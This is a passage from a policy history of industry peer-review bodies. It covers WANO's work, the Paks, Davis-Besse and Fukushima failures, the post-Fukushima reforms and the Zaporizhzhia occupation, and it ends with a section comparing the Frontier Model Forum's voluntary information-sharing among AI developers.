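The IAEA's review missions also last about three weeks and bring in experienced people from other countries, who cover much the same areas. According to the IAEA's *Operational safety practices in nuclear power plants*, the missions compare a plant with practices that have worked in other countries, and the plant can have a follow-up visit to show what it has done since.

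Only a government can request an IAEA review mission, and GAO found in the early 1990s that the missions had reached few plants. The host country chose which reactor the team would see. The IAEA typically reviewed six or seven reactors a year and had reached 61 of the world's 412, or about 15 per cent, and only 13 of the 61 that were of Soviet design. Seven countries with reactors had never received a team. GAO also found little follow-up on whether plants had acted on the recommendations.

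WANO reached most stations in ten years. The IAEA, at six or seven visits a year, would have needed about sixty years to visit every reactor once. Companies find it less awkward to host a team from other companies that reports privately than a team of foreigners invited by their government. Operators could also send their own engineers, while the IAEA had to borrow engineers. By the late 1990s the two bodies were working together so that no plant had to host both kinds of team within two years.

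An outsider has a reasonable chance of finding an IAEA report on a particular plant but practically none of finding WANO's. According to WANO's 2025 guideline, the IAEA keeps a database of missions since 1991 whose reports the country concerned has agreed to release, and shares it on request with people in the nuclear industry.

Wahlström and colleagues also contrasted the reviews with inspections by regulators, which are formal because regulators have the power to intervene. People are careful what they say to someone who can close their plant. WANO's reviewers had no such power, and Kovynev described them as partners of the plant rather than inspectors. This must have made conversation easier, but it also meant that a plant could carry on as before after a review.

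### What outsiders can check, and where a bad plant can hide

An obvious objection is that the public has to take the operators' word, because nobody outside can read the reports or see whether a plant acted on them. The worldwide averages that Pate showed the NRC looked excellent, but someone living near a reactor could not find out from WANO which quartile it was in.

Even the NRC's chairman, Meserve, learned little when he asked Pate about Russia's plan to extend the lives of its oldest reactors, a plan that worried many Western specialists. Pate answered that the Russians had worked very hard, that he had the highest regard for them, and that their pressurised-water reactors were "pretty rugged". Meserve did not press him on the other old type, the RBMK, and acknowledged that WANO's dealings with its members were confidential. Pate had read many of the review reports, but he could not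 have voiced any doubts about particular Russian plants in a public meeting.

WANO's defenders can reply that informing the public was never its job, since the regulator is responsible for protecting the public and can ask for the reports. This is a fair answer in the United States, but a much weaker one where the regulator cannot stand up to the operator, because the secret review may be the only competent inspection the plant gets. Wahlström and colleagues thought WANO might one day need to explain its work to the public, but advised it to avoid anything outsiders could interpret as a ranking of the world's plants.

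A bad plant could also put off its review, because hosting one was voluntary in this period and became an obligation only later. In May 2002, 7 per cent of the world's stations, about fourteen, had neither had a review nor agreed a date, and WANO did not publicly name them. They may have included some of the worst plants, or some whose managers were busy. Members could put pressure on a reluctant operator, and Wahlström and colleagues suggest that some plants gave in to "a mounting pressure" to invite a team. They also say that a review could be pointless if the plant was not interested in the results.

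It was harder to stay out of WANO entirely. By 2001 all the operators were members and nearly every reactor was reporting its figures, with 428 covered by the index. A plant that kept breaking down could not hide it from the others, though a plant with good figures could still hide bad habits. WANO also began to review some reactors before they started up, when managers can correct a fault without losing any electricity. It did the first two of these reviews in 2003 at Khmelnytskyi and Rivne, where Ukraine planned to complete reactors to replace Chernobyl's output.

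The accident at Paks is harder to explain because the plant was open with WANO. Paks was the first plant to host a peer review, and eleven years later it was still a very active and conscientious member, according to Nuclear Engineering International. On 10 April 2003, a batch of its nuclear fuel was badly damaged while staff were cleaning it with special equipment. The accident rated level 3 on the seven-level international scale of nuclear events. Aleš John, who chaired WANO's Moscow centre, said the main cause was that the cleaning equipment was poorly designed and Paks had operated it badly. The magazine compared Paks with Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant with the corroded reactor lid, which also had an excellent reputation until its problems became known.

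Poor design was among the things WANO's reviewers were least equipped to notice, and they were visiting a plant whose managers had good reason to think well of it. In a newsletter from about that time, WANO acknowledged that investigators of several recent events had usually found warning signs that senior managers at the plants had missed. Its governing board promised guidance on decision-making and told review teams to look harder for over-confidence, but WANO conceded in the newsletter that neither step would help if a plant's managers did not believe there was a risk.

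## 2011 to 2021: Fukushima and the reform of WANO

About 380 executives from 34 countries attended WANO's general meeting in Berlin in October 2003, six months after the fuel accident at Paks (WANO, 2003). Rolf Gullberg, the chairman of the Paris centre, reminded them of eight recent failures at nuclear sites. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Good is not good enough*, his list included Paks, the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse and the falsification of data by Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO). TEPCO had admitted in 2002 that it had falsified inspection records for years.

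Hajimu Maeda, WANO's chairman, warned of a "pit of self-satisfaction" in which operators lose the motivation to learn from others. Sig Berg, the managing director, said that in all the recent serious events, managers had put up with faulty equipment, felt pressure to keep producing and failed to criticise themselves. "Most deadly of all", he said, they believed their plant was doing well when it no longer was.

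Robert Saunders, whose company ran Davis-Besse, gave the meeting a good example. In 2001 the plant had run at 99.7 per cent of its possible output, and other operators came to learn from it. Engineers had known for years that reactors of its type were prone to cracks that leaked coolant, and the staff were changing some air filters daily instead of monthly because of deposits, but they explained these signs away. Duke Power, by contrast, had followed Électricité de France's trouble with cracked reactor lids in the early 1990s and dealt well with the same problem.

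Berg told the members to be concerned about any operator that took no part in WANO or whose performance was slipping. The magazine's report of his speech includes no mention of a penalty. Two years later in Budapest, the next chairman, William Cavanaugh, warned that a serious accident anywhere could delay the revival of nuclear power by another 15 or 20 years, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

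### What TEPCO knew and what its reviewers looked at

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the power lines to Fukushima Daiichi, a TEPCO plant with six reactors on Japan's Pacific coast. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, and emergency diesel generators started. Forty-one minutes after the earthquake, the first of seven tsunamis arrived. The highest reached 14 to 15 metres, according to INPO's *Lessons Learned from the Nuclear Accident* (2012), but the plant was designed for waves of about 6 metres. The water flooded the generators and electrical equipment, and the cores of the three reactors overheated and were severely damaged. More than 140,000 people had to leave their homes.

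According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American research institute, TEPCO ran simulations in 2008 which suggested that it had seriously underestimated the tsunami risk. It did not follow them up, and it told the regulator, NISA, about them only on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. European operators had greatly strengthened their defences against extreme natural events after a flood at the French plant of Blayais in 1999. Japanese operators knew about this, and the Carnegie Endowment concluded that TEPCO could and should have done the same.

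WANO had reviewed TEPCO's plants, but not often. TEPCO lists reviews of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its largest plant, in 1999 and 2010. The Japan Nuclear Technology Institute (JANTI), a Japanese industry body, reviewed Fukushima Daiichi in January 2006 and planned a four-day follow-up for May 2007, according to a TEPCO notice. In a 2011 lecture, *Post-Fukushima WANO*, the association's managing director, George Felgate, claimed that every station in the world had had a peer review. If so, WANO must have reviewed Fukushima Daiichi at some point, unless Felgate was counting reviews by bodies such as JANTI. He also admitted that 21 stations had missed the six-year goal for reviews, some by many years.

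More frequent reviews would probably not have found the problem, because WANO's teams paid little attention to design. Earthquake specialists calculate the height of the wave that a plant must withstand, the company's head office adopts the figure, and the regulator accepts it. A visiting maintenance engineer would have had no reason to question it, and could not have known about the 2008 simulations unless someone at TEPCO had mentioned them.

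The failure to learn from other operators' experience is harder to excuse. WANO existed so that operators in Japan, for example, would learn from a flood at a plant in France. Felgate's lecture ended with a list, headed "Should We Have Been Better Prepared?", of storms, floods, earthquakes and a tsunami that had struck nuclear plants since 1974, including the flood at Blayais in France. He also said that 62 per cent of the most important events of 2010 were directly related to experience that operators already had.

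Blandford and May offer a likely explanation. They noticed that operators more often carried out lessons that also made a plant more efficient, such as better procedures, than lessons that required immediate spending to prevent an uncertain disaster, such as flood defences. Free riding explains only part of this, because TEPCO itself had a great deal to lose. Its losses were so large that the Japanese state had to take control of the company in 2012 to keep it solvent. But because its assets were limited, even TEPCO did not face the whole cost of the accident.

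World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO* reported WANO's position that the accident "was not a failure of WANO", though it had revealed gaps in the association's work. That is fair to the review teams, who did the job the members had given them, but less fair as a judgement of the members, who had chosen to leave design out of the reviews. In April 2011 Laurent Stricker, then WANO's chairman, said more bluntly that the industry had been overconfident and had applied the lessons of earlier accidents to how reactors were run but not to their design, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011).

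### The cost to other operators

In August 2012, 48 Japanese reactors were idle (Felgate, 2012, *Post-Fukushima WANO*). TEPCO had owned 17 reactors before the accident, so at least 31 of the idle ones belonged to other companies, whose plants had not had an accident. Those companies had to replace the lost output, largely with imported gas and oil. By the end of 2021, only ten Japanese reactors had returned to service.

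The accident also affected German operators, although their plants faced no tsunami risk. In the autumn of 2010, the government had extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors. Within days of the accident it ordered the oldest off the grid, and in the summer of 2011 parliament closed eight reactors and set closing dates no later than 2022 for the other nine. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, says the accident moved "not a few countries" towards phasing out nuclear power.

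As after Chernobyl, the damage to the nuclear industry depended on how each government reacted. Felgate counted 66 plants under construction worldwide in August 2011, and China was soon starting about one new project a month.

On 17 March 2011, six days after the tsunami, WANO asked every member to verify that its plants could cope with a total loss of power, a flood, and a fire or flood caused by an earthquake. Every plant except the two at Fukushima replied by the 13 May deadline, according to World Nuclear News' *Accident mitigation*. The European Union separately put its member states' plants through "stress tests".

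The most common gap that operators reported to WANO, with 218 cases, was equipment that a plant would need after an earthquake but that was not certified to survive one. Another 203 cases concerned missing or inadequate procedures, and 151 concerned equipment for severe accidents that was stored or positioned badly. In 79 cases, equipment was unavailable or did not work. The operators were reporting on their own plants, so the true numbers may have been higher.

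A team from INPO, its member utilities and WANO went to Japan in April 2012 at TEPCO's request and concluded that TEPCO's preparations had been similar to those at many other stations. WANO had been reviewing plants for almost twenty years by then, so the replies are stronger evidence than TEPCO's conduct that WANO's reviews were too narrow. But WANO also got those replies from nearly every nuclear plant in the world in eight weeks, which no other body could have done.

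### The commission and its twelve projects

WANO's board set up a Post-Fukushima Commission on 30 March 2011. Its 14 members were chief executives and other senior industry figures from 12 countries. Its chairman was Tom Mitchell, head of Canada's Ontario Power Generation, who later chaired WANO. Two members came from Japan, one from Kansai Electric and one from JANTI, but none came from TEPCO or a regulator. The commission met four times and sent a delegation to see TEPCO's management, according to the Energy Industry Report (2012).

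It made five recommendations: widen WANO's work, plan a worldwide response to emergencies, strengthen peer review, make the association more visible, and make its four regions more consistent. The board approved them on 23 October 2011, and the general meeting in Shenzhen, China, voted for them unanimously two days later. WANO turned them into twelve projects. These were the main changes.

| | Before 2011 | After the reform |
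|---|---|---|
| Review of each station | A goal of every six years | An obligation every four years, with a follow-up after two |
| Score | Only for members that asked | After every review, in confidence to the member's chief executive |
| Review of head offices | Voluntary, and rare outside North America | An obligation every six years |
| Review before a reactor starts | A few, from 2003 | A regular programme, before the first fuel goes in |
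| Scope | Mainly the daily running of the plant | Also emergencies, severe accidents, fuel storage and some aspects of design |
| London office | Co-ordinated the regional centres | Oversees them and sets common standards |

WANO needed many more people to meet the shorter interval. Reviewing about 200 stations every four years means 50 reviews a year, nearly twice its earlier pace. In a 2013 interview with WANO's new leaders, Dalrymple reported that the staff would grow from 170 in 2011 to nearly 400 by 2014. WANO also agreed to count reviews by other bodies if they were as thorough as its own, so that plants would not have to host two teams.

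TEPCO's record suggests that WANO is applying the new interval in practice. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had two reviews in its first decade or so of hosting WANO's teams, then its third in 2012 and its eighth in May and June 2026. When TEPCO announced the eighth, it noted that reviews now take place every four years.

WANO's new score is weaker than INPO's because only the rated operator's chief executive receives it. Peter Prozesky, then WANO's chief executive, told EPRI Journal, the magazine of an American research institute, that he would like chief executives to discuss their ratings with each other, which suggests that they were not already doing so.

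The reviews of head offices may be the most valuable change. At Peach Bottom the executives had been the problem, and at TEPCO the decision to do nothing about the 2008 simulations was one that a plant manager would not make alone. British Energy, the first operator outside North America to invite a head-office review, had one in 2001. David Gilchrist, who ran its power stations, told the Berlin meeting that the areas needing improvement were "just about everything". Two years later, a follow-up found progress "unacceptably slow", and the company brought in outside experts and put four people with nuclear experience on its board. By 2018 every member had hosted a head-office review, according to WANO's account of the reform in Nuclear Plant Journal (2018).

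WANO has the most influence over a plant that has not yet started. Its teams watch the new crews handle simulated accidents, and it had done 13 of these pre-startup reviews by mid-2013, including one at Bushehr in Iran. Prozesky said that WANO requires the operator to correct any shortcomings before loading fuel, but he did not say what it would do if an operator refused. A company new to nuclear power needs WANO's help and usually wants a good reputation with its own government, so refusing would hurt it.

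Design was the hardest subject, and Jacques Regaldo, who became chairman in 2013, was still working out which aspects of it WANO should review. Reviewers now check whether a plant properly manages the design features it needs for safety, but they neither evaluate the design nor recommend changes to it. Under today's rules, a team at Fukushima Daiichi would probably have asked how the crew would cool the reactors without electricity, and might have exposed how poor the preparations were, but it would have had no mandate to say that the plant needed defences against a 15-metre wave.

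Reviewers check whether plants have acted on the lessons of other operators' accidents. 蘇 (2017), an engineer from Taiwan's power company, described his part in a review of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in *參與世界核能發電協會東京中心舉辦之2017年柏崎刈羽核能電廠同業評估任務*. His whole job was to go through 101 recommendations from 12 of WANO's reports on major events and interview the person responsible for each. Members must carry out these recommendations. If WANO had issued a recommendation based on the Blayais flood and sent a reviewer to ask about it, TEPCO would at least have had to answer.

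The London office gained authority in 2013, when WANO changed its managing director's title to chief executive. Prozesky explained that members had complained of uneven work across the regions. WANO now also reviews its own offices every four years. Regaldo declined to share the results of the first such review with Dalrymple.

Two of the twelve projects deal mainly with the aftermath of an accident. One is a plan for helping a member in an emergency, which Prozesky listed second in *Safety seven years on*. The other is to send chief executives a short factual report when an incident at a plant makes the news, so that they can answer questions in their own countries. Like the quick joint response of the chemical firms in Responsible Care, this limits the contagion effect but doesn't make an accident less likely.

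### Results

Public evidence that the reforms made plants safer is scarce, and most of it comes from WANO. Felgate said in 2011 that the performance indicators had stopped improving about five years earlier, before the accident, and that the gap between the best and worst quarters of plants had not closed.

Reporting of mishaps improved. About 30 reactors sent WANO no reports in 2011, and Regaldo claimed in 2013 that no such reactors remained. Prozesky later said that a reactor still occasionally went a whole year without reporting anything.

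An incident at Kori in South Korea shows that a unanimous vote could guarantee little. On 9 February 2012, or 8 February by Felgate's account, a mistake during maintenance cut the outside power to one reactor. One emergency generator failed to start and the other was out of service, so the reactor had no alternating current for 12 minutes. It was already shut down for refuelling, and its cooling water warmed from 37 to 58 degrees. The station manager hid the incident from the regulator and from head office. This was eleven months after Fukushima and less than four months after Shenzhen. The plant's owner, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, had a seat on Mitchell's commission. In a survey that May, only 23 per cent of the staff answered positively when asked whether safety was the overriding priority.

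WANO's *Peer Review* showcases a 2015 review at Ohi, a Kansai Electric plant. It reports that managers there had been so busy with modifications to satisfy Japan's new safety rules that the control of safety during shutdowns had got worse, and that they changed course after the visiting team spotted this. The example is a good one because the regulator's demands had helped to create the risk. But WANO chose it, and nobody can say how many review reports were ignored.

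Prozesky said that some of the post-Fukushima initiatives remained "fragile" and that low electricity prices were making operators in a few countries less determined to finish them. Ten years after the accident, in the IAEA interview *Building Trust in Nuclear's Safety Culture*, Mitchell told Madsen that having a voluntary body devoted to safety should help operators earn the public's trust, but he offered no measure of whether it had.

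Outside assessments are few. Blandford and May described WANO as an advisory body and thought INPO's model would be hard to extend to other countries because their laws, policies and priorities differ. They wrote in 2012, before most of the changes had taken effect, but the weaker score and the lack of a worldwide regulator support their view.

### Can WANO expel or expose a member?

Critics say that WANO cannot in practice expel a bad member or expose it. They appear to be right about expulsion. *WANO expands scope of activities*, a trade report reposted by Kearney (2011), said that members who did not comply with the new review schedule would face "sanctions", but did not specify them. None of the twelve projects is a system of penalties. There is also no visible sign that WANO has ever expelled a member. Every operator of a commercial plant belonged to it in 2012, and *WANO and the Commercial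 Nuclear Industry*, a briefing by Chigusa (2023), still put the membership at more than 125 companies with about 460 reactors.

Expulsion would be a weak threat in any case, since the operator could keep running its reactors. The members' leverage comes from what an operator wants from them, such as help with a new reactor or a good report to show its government.

Within the industry, poor performance at a plant is harder to hide than it was in 2002. Chief executives can no longer avoid a score, and members receive analyses of one another's serious incidents. WANO has also agreed to exchange information with the IAEA under a memorandum of September 2012.

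The public sees no more of the reviews than before. In June 2012 Vladimir Asmolov, WANO's president and a member of the commission, proposed publishing them. Regaldo ruled it out the next year because people "say things differently when they know what they say is public". WANO had always made this argument, and it has some force.

It is less convincing as a reason for keeping reports from a regulator. In 2012 Japan replaced NISA with a more independent body, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). In June 2016 the NRA asked to read the peer review reports on Japanese plants as part of its inspections. According to an NRA timeline, its officials negotiated with WANO over a memorandum and met WANO's chief executive in London in May 2018. In February 2019 WANO's governing board decided it could not accept the request for the time being.

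If the policy that Pate described in 2002 still held, a Japanese operator was free to show the regulator its own report. But the board rejected a standing arrangement under which the regulator would not have had to ask, even though TEPCO had taken three years to tell Japan's previous regulator about its tsunami simulations.

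## 2022 to 2026: the association during the war in Ukraine

On 6 July 2022, WANO formally approved the Chernobyl plant's permanent move from its Moscow centre to its Paris one. The plant had stopped producing electricity years before, but its staff still looked after spent fuel and the ruined fourth reactor. According to Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022), the plant moved because Russian forces had seized the site after invading Ukraine on 24 February and the Moscow centre had not condemned them.

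Operators in Russia and Ukraine still stood to lose from a serious accident in either country. WANO's founders had wanted it to be independent of governments, but these operators belonged to states at war with each other.

### Ukraine leaves the Moscow centre

Energoatom, the state company that ran Ukraine's four other plants, had already left. On 9 March Chernobyl lost its outside power, and more than 20,000 spent fuel assemblies there depended on electric pumps for cooling. Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian nuclear scientists should shout about seizure of Ukrainian NPPs* quotes Energoatom's head, Petro Kotin, who complained on television that day that many people worked at the Moscow centre and ought to be shouting that a member's plants were under fire, "but we don't hear any voices". Speaking up would have been risky for staff in Moscow, because Russia had just introduced long prison sentences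 for spreading what it considered false information about its army.

A week later Kotin appealed to the board of the Paris centre and asked WANO's leaders to help stop what he called nuclear terrorism. On 31 March WANO's governing board agreed to transfer Energoatom and all its plants to the Paris centre, according to Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022). A Ukrainian government notice of the same title listed fifteen reactors, including the six at Zaporizhzhia, which Russian troops had held since early March.

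Energoatom had agreed to part of the move before the war. In October 2019 it agreed that the Paris centre would carry out all its peer reviews from 2022, as World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022* reported. The chairman of the Moscow centre also signed the agreement. The two centres had reviewed the Rivne plant together in February 2017, the first time any two centres had done so. The invasion then led Energoatom to break with the Moscow centre completely.

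WANO's regional structure made the break fairly easy. Energoatom could leave the Russians without leaving the association, and the governing board did not have to choose between them. Ukrainian engineers lost regular contact with the largest group of people who run Soviet-designed reactors, but not with everyone who does. Chornobyl NPP reported that in March 2026 the Paris centre supported a seminar on paperless working at Temelín, a Czech plant with reactors of the same family as Ukraine's.

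But the same structure makes shared membership poor evidence of contact. Energoatom and Rosenergoatom, the company that runs Russia's nuclear plants, can both belong to WANO for years without their engineers ever meeting.

### Who speaks for Zaporizhzhia

For the first months of the occupation, Ukrainian staff kept running Zaporizhzhia for Energoatom while Russian soldiers controlled the site. On 5 October 2022 President Putin issued a decree transferring the plant to Russia, which Ukraine called "null and void". Rosenergoatom set up a subsidiary to run the plant and later made Yury Chernichuk, a former Energoatom engineer, its director. Energoatom responded by paying a bonus on every worker's salary into a fund for staff who refused to transfer to the Russian company, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators back Ukraine for Zaporizhzhia ownership*.

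WANO's founders hardly competed with one another and had not faced a dispute in which two members wanted the same plant. Chernichuk has described the profit from running it as substantial and talked of supplying customers from Lisbon to Vladivostok.

WANO's members held their general meeting in Prague in the same month as Putin's decree. The governing board resolved to keep WANO united in supporting Zaporizhzhia and to make sure that no member station became isolated from the industry. World Nuclear News' *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia* reported that Ingemar Engkvist, then the chief executive, said WANO would normally have scheduled a peer review there at once but could not until its people would be safe. The IAEA, which had reached far fewer plants than WANO in peacetime, did gain access to the plant. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, had visited in September,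 and its experts were still stationed there two years later. Grossi could negotiate with both presidents, while WANO had no comparable access to either government.

In January 2026 Chernichuk told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that Zaporizhzhia was not taking part in WANO. He called this "a political decision" by WANO and said the plant was taking steps to restore full cooperation. WANO does not seem to have confirmed or explained this, and Chernichuk has an obvious interest in presenting his plant as the victim. But the known work of the Paris centre fits his account. Energoatom (2026) reported that its Rivne, Khmelnytskyi and South Ukraine plants had evaluated themselves by WANO's methods at the end of 2025 and would start closer performance monitoring in 2026, but it did not mention Zaporizhzhia.

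The most likely explanation is that WANO still regards the plant as Energoatom's. Energoatom cannot send anyone there, and admitting the Russian subsidiary as the plant's operator would look like accepting the seizure. If so, the plant belongs to WANO only through Energoatom, which does not control it, and the Russian subsidiary that does has no membership of its own. WANO would then have denied the Russians something they wanted, but also broken its promise that no station would be isolated.

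This arrangement may not last. In November 2026 a commission from Russia's regulator started work at the plant on an operating licence for its third reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian regulator considers licence for Zaporizhzhia unit 3* (2026). All six reactors are shut down, but if the Russians restart one, WANO will have to deal with Rosenergoatom's subsidiary or leave a working commercial reactor outside its reviews.

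### Calls for Russia's exclusion

No operator appears to have publicly asked WANO to expel or suspend Rosenergoatom, but Ukrainian officials have sought penalties elsewhere. At an industry exhibition in Paris in 2023, Kotin raised the question of international sanctions on Rosatom, the state corporation that owns Rosenergoatom, according to Energoatom's *ZNPP occupation for over 20 months is a gross violation* (2023). The head of the Chornobyl NPP has asked the IAEA to punish Rosatom for helping to cover up the occupation.

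In January 2026 Ukraine's energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, raised the possibility of suspending Russia from the IAEA's Board of Governors. He argued that a country that deliberately harms nuclear safety should not have a full say in the agency's policy (Ukraine's Ministry of Energy, 2026).

A member might have made such a request to WANO in private, but Ukrainian officials have been so outspoken elsewhere that they would have had little reason to keep it quiet. They may have thought a request pointless, since Rosenergoatom could not order the army out of Zaporizhzhia and expulsion would not have closed any Russian reactor. WANO had also already given Energoatom what it most needed, a place outside the Moscow centre.

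### The Abu Dhabi resolution

In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region, which has a nuclear plant with Chernobyl-type reactors. Both countries now had plants near the fighting, and on 28 September, at the general meeting in Abu Dhabi, WANO's governing board updated its 2022 resolution to cover both.

The board declared its "firm intention to provide a focused support" to Zaporizhzhia, Kursk and other plants close to military operations. It limited this support to what was necessary for safe operation and "within WANO competence and mandate", and specified no staff, money or deadline. It repeated the promise that no member station would become isolated. Its most specific request was that members promptly review WANO's recommendations from past major events, so that their own plants would be ready for war, severe weather or other disruption.

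The board called military activity around Zaporizhzhia and Kursk "a persistent and unacceptable risk" and said that any such activity near a nuclear plant directly violated the IAEA's principles for nuclear safety in wartime. But it did not name an attacker, mention that Russia was occupying the Zaporizhzhia plant, ask Russia to leave, or name the plant's rightful operator. It asked "all parties" to let operators work without interference, which Energoatom could take as a complaint about the army that had seized its plant, and Rosenergoatom as a complaint about Ukrainian drones.

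That same month the IAEA's General Conference (2024) expressed "grave concern" that Russia had not withdrawn "its military and other personnel" from Zaporizhzhia. The "other personnel" presumably included Rosenergoatom's managers. Russia also belongs to the IAEA, so Russian membership does not by itself prevent an organisation from naming Russia.

The board adopted the text as an ordinary resolution under British company law, which needs only a simple majority. Governors from the other three centres could probably have outvoted the Moscow centre's and named Russia, but they seem to have preferred a text that everyone could accept.

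Rosenergoatom's chief executive, Alexander Shutikov, attended the meeting. Afterwards a representative of Zaporizhzhia's operator told TASS that Russia and the IAEA both treated safety at the plant as a top priority and would keep working together. Russian officials could therefore use the meeting to present the running of the seized plant as ordinary cooperation.

### WANO's statements in 2026

WANO was even vaguer on 26 April 2026, the fortieth anniversary of the Chernobyl accident. It repeated that an event at any one plant affects the entire industry, and acknowledged that military activity had endangered plants "in certain regions, including the area where Chernobyl is located" (WANO, 2026). It did not name Ukraine, Russia or Zaporizhzhia.

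European regulators had been much more direct a few weeks earlier. The *ENSREG-WENRA Statement on Ukraine 2026* (2026), issued by two of their groups, cited frequent reports of Russian drones and missiles over Ukraine's operating plants. Regulators risked less by saying this because they work for governments, which had already taken sides.

On 17 May 2026 a drone hit an electrical generator outside the inner security perimeter of Barakah, the nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates. The strike started a fire and left one reactor relying on diesel generators for about a day. Nobody was hurt and radiation levels stayed normal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026). WANO issued a statement, as did the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. The latter's *Statement on drone attack near the Barakah Nuclear Power Plant*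 (2026) called attacks on energy infrastructure "reckless and unacceptable" and promised to work with WANO and the IAEA to promote restraint.

More than 400 people from 38 countries attended WANO's next general meeting, in Tokyo at the end of September 2026. World Nuclear News' *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (2026) reports discussions of performance trends, new technology and small reactors, and does not mention a resolution on the war. In November, regulators from 38 countries warned of a growing risk of a nuclear accident in Ukraine that winter and called on Moscow to stop attacking the power system, according to УНН's *Регуляторы 38 стран предупредили о риске ядерной аварии в Украине этой зимой* (2026).

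### Accidents and attacks

Peer review addresses things an operator controls, such as training, procedures and maintenance. It cannot make a drone strike less likely, and no review at Barakah could have kept the drone away.

Reviewers can still help a plant get through an attack. When a plant loses outside power, its crew faces much the same task whether a storm or a missile cut the line. The generators must start and have enough fuel, and the crew must have practised. WANO has checked these preparations more closely since Fukushima, which is why the board's request to review old recommendations made sense.

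But good preparation helps only for a limited time. ENSREG and WENRA warned that nuclear plants are not designed to run on emergency diesel generators for long periods. On 27 November 2026 Zaporizhzhia was running on them for the 28th time since the invasion, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). Repair crews needed a truce to reach the power lines, and the IAEA was trying to arrange one, which would be its ninth.

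In the example of the ten operators, each had a reason to press a careless neighbour to take precautions, and the neighbour could take them. In a war, generals and presidents are the people who can make an attack less likely. They may have other reasons to care about a nuclear disaster, but they are unlikely to care much about a fall in the value of foreign utilities.

The war has not so far turned the public against nuclear power as Chernobyl did. WANO counted about 60 reactors under construction worldwide in 2024, and in September 2026 the Senate of Italy, which had given up nuclear power after Chernobyl, approved a return to it. But no attack has caused a large release of radiation, and the war also made imported gas more expensive, which helped the case for reactors. A release at Zaporizhzhia could still badly harm operators elsewhere, even if they had done nothing wrong.

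### Open contacts or a shield for Rosenergoatom

The best argument for WANO's restraint is that its members need to know how Russian plants are run. A badly run reactor at Kursk would endanger Ukrainians as well as Russians. If a condemnation had driven Rosenergoatom out, its plants might have lost their outside reviewers, and other members might have stopped receiving reports of Russian mishaps. Nobody outside WANO can read the reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how useful this contact has been. Each side stayed in touch with the rest of the industry, but there is no public evidence that WANO kept Russian and Ukrainian engineers talking to each other.

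Critics can answer that Rosenergoatom is responsible for how its subsidiary runs Zaporizhzhia. In July 2026 the Ukrainian Nuclear Society, a professional body, wrote to Grossi that the number of licensed staff there had fallen from 159 to 22, and that only about 3,000 of nearly 11,000 pre-war employees still had access to the plant. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian industry group challenges Grossi's assessment of staffing crisis* reported that the letter also cited investigations into the illegal detention and torture of hundreds of plant workers and local residents. According to the society and Energoatom, at least 14 employees remained in long-term captivity.

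The society is Ukrainian and not neutral in the war. Its count of licensed staff may also leave out Russians, whose numbers and qualifications it says are unknown abroad. Grossi had said in April that the plant was "adequately staffed, considering it is in cold shutdown", a state in which the fuel needs far less attention than in a running reactor. Even so, a peer review depends on staff speaking frankly to visitors, which people who fear arrest cannot do.

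WANO could have criticised the staffing and working conditions at Zaporizhzhia without taking a position on the war. Its peer reviews ordinarily consider whether a plant has enough qualified people and whether they can do their jobs without intimidation. One of the IAEA principles that WANO endorsed in 2024 and again in 2026 is that staff must be able to make decisions free of undue pressure. WANO also had a precedent from the 1990s, when its board told the G7 about dangerous conditions at Chernobyl's third reactor. If it has taken a similar step over Zaporizhzhia, nobody has disclosed it.

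## 2023 to 2026: the joint safety bodies of frontier AI developers

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, four American companies competing to build the most capable AI models, founded a joint safety body called the Frontier Model Forum. Unlike INPO and WANO, it was not founded in response to a disaster. Its founders promised to share good practice with one another, lawmakers and researchers, according to The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023).

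The Forum is a non-profit trade association overseen by a board of representatives from its member companies, and it does not lobby, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. In October 2023 it hired its first director, Chris Meserole, from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. It also announced a research fund of more than $10 million, Reuters (2023) reported. INPO was spending several times that amount every year by 1985. Amazon and Meta later joined the four founders, according to a 2024 speaker's biography, BBB National Programs' *Chris Meserole*, which did not list Elon Musk's xAI as a member.

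According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a company that wanted to join in 2024 had to show that it could develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It also had to acknowledge publicly that such models carry risks, have a record of taking safety seriously, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work. These are sensible criteria for choosing partners, but WANO's founders wanted every operator to join, above all the ones they distrusted. Because a developer that took safety lightly would not qualify for the Forum, the firm most likely to cause an accident may also be the least likely to belong.

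In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* lists:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards;
- threats, such as groups that might attack or misuse a model;
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, hacking, or a model's ability to act on its own.

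The agreement is voluntary. It "enables signatories to share" such information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, whereas WANO's members have a duty to report their mishaps to one another. The Forum's agreement has no category for a developer's own mishaps, although many would involve a flaw or a dangerous capability. In a May 2026 brief, the Forum treated incident reporting as a separate and more formal matter.

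In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, also planned to use the Forum to exchange information about Chinese attempts to steal their technology, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD. The three firms agreed on this fairly easily, perhaps because no member had to admit a fault of its own.

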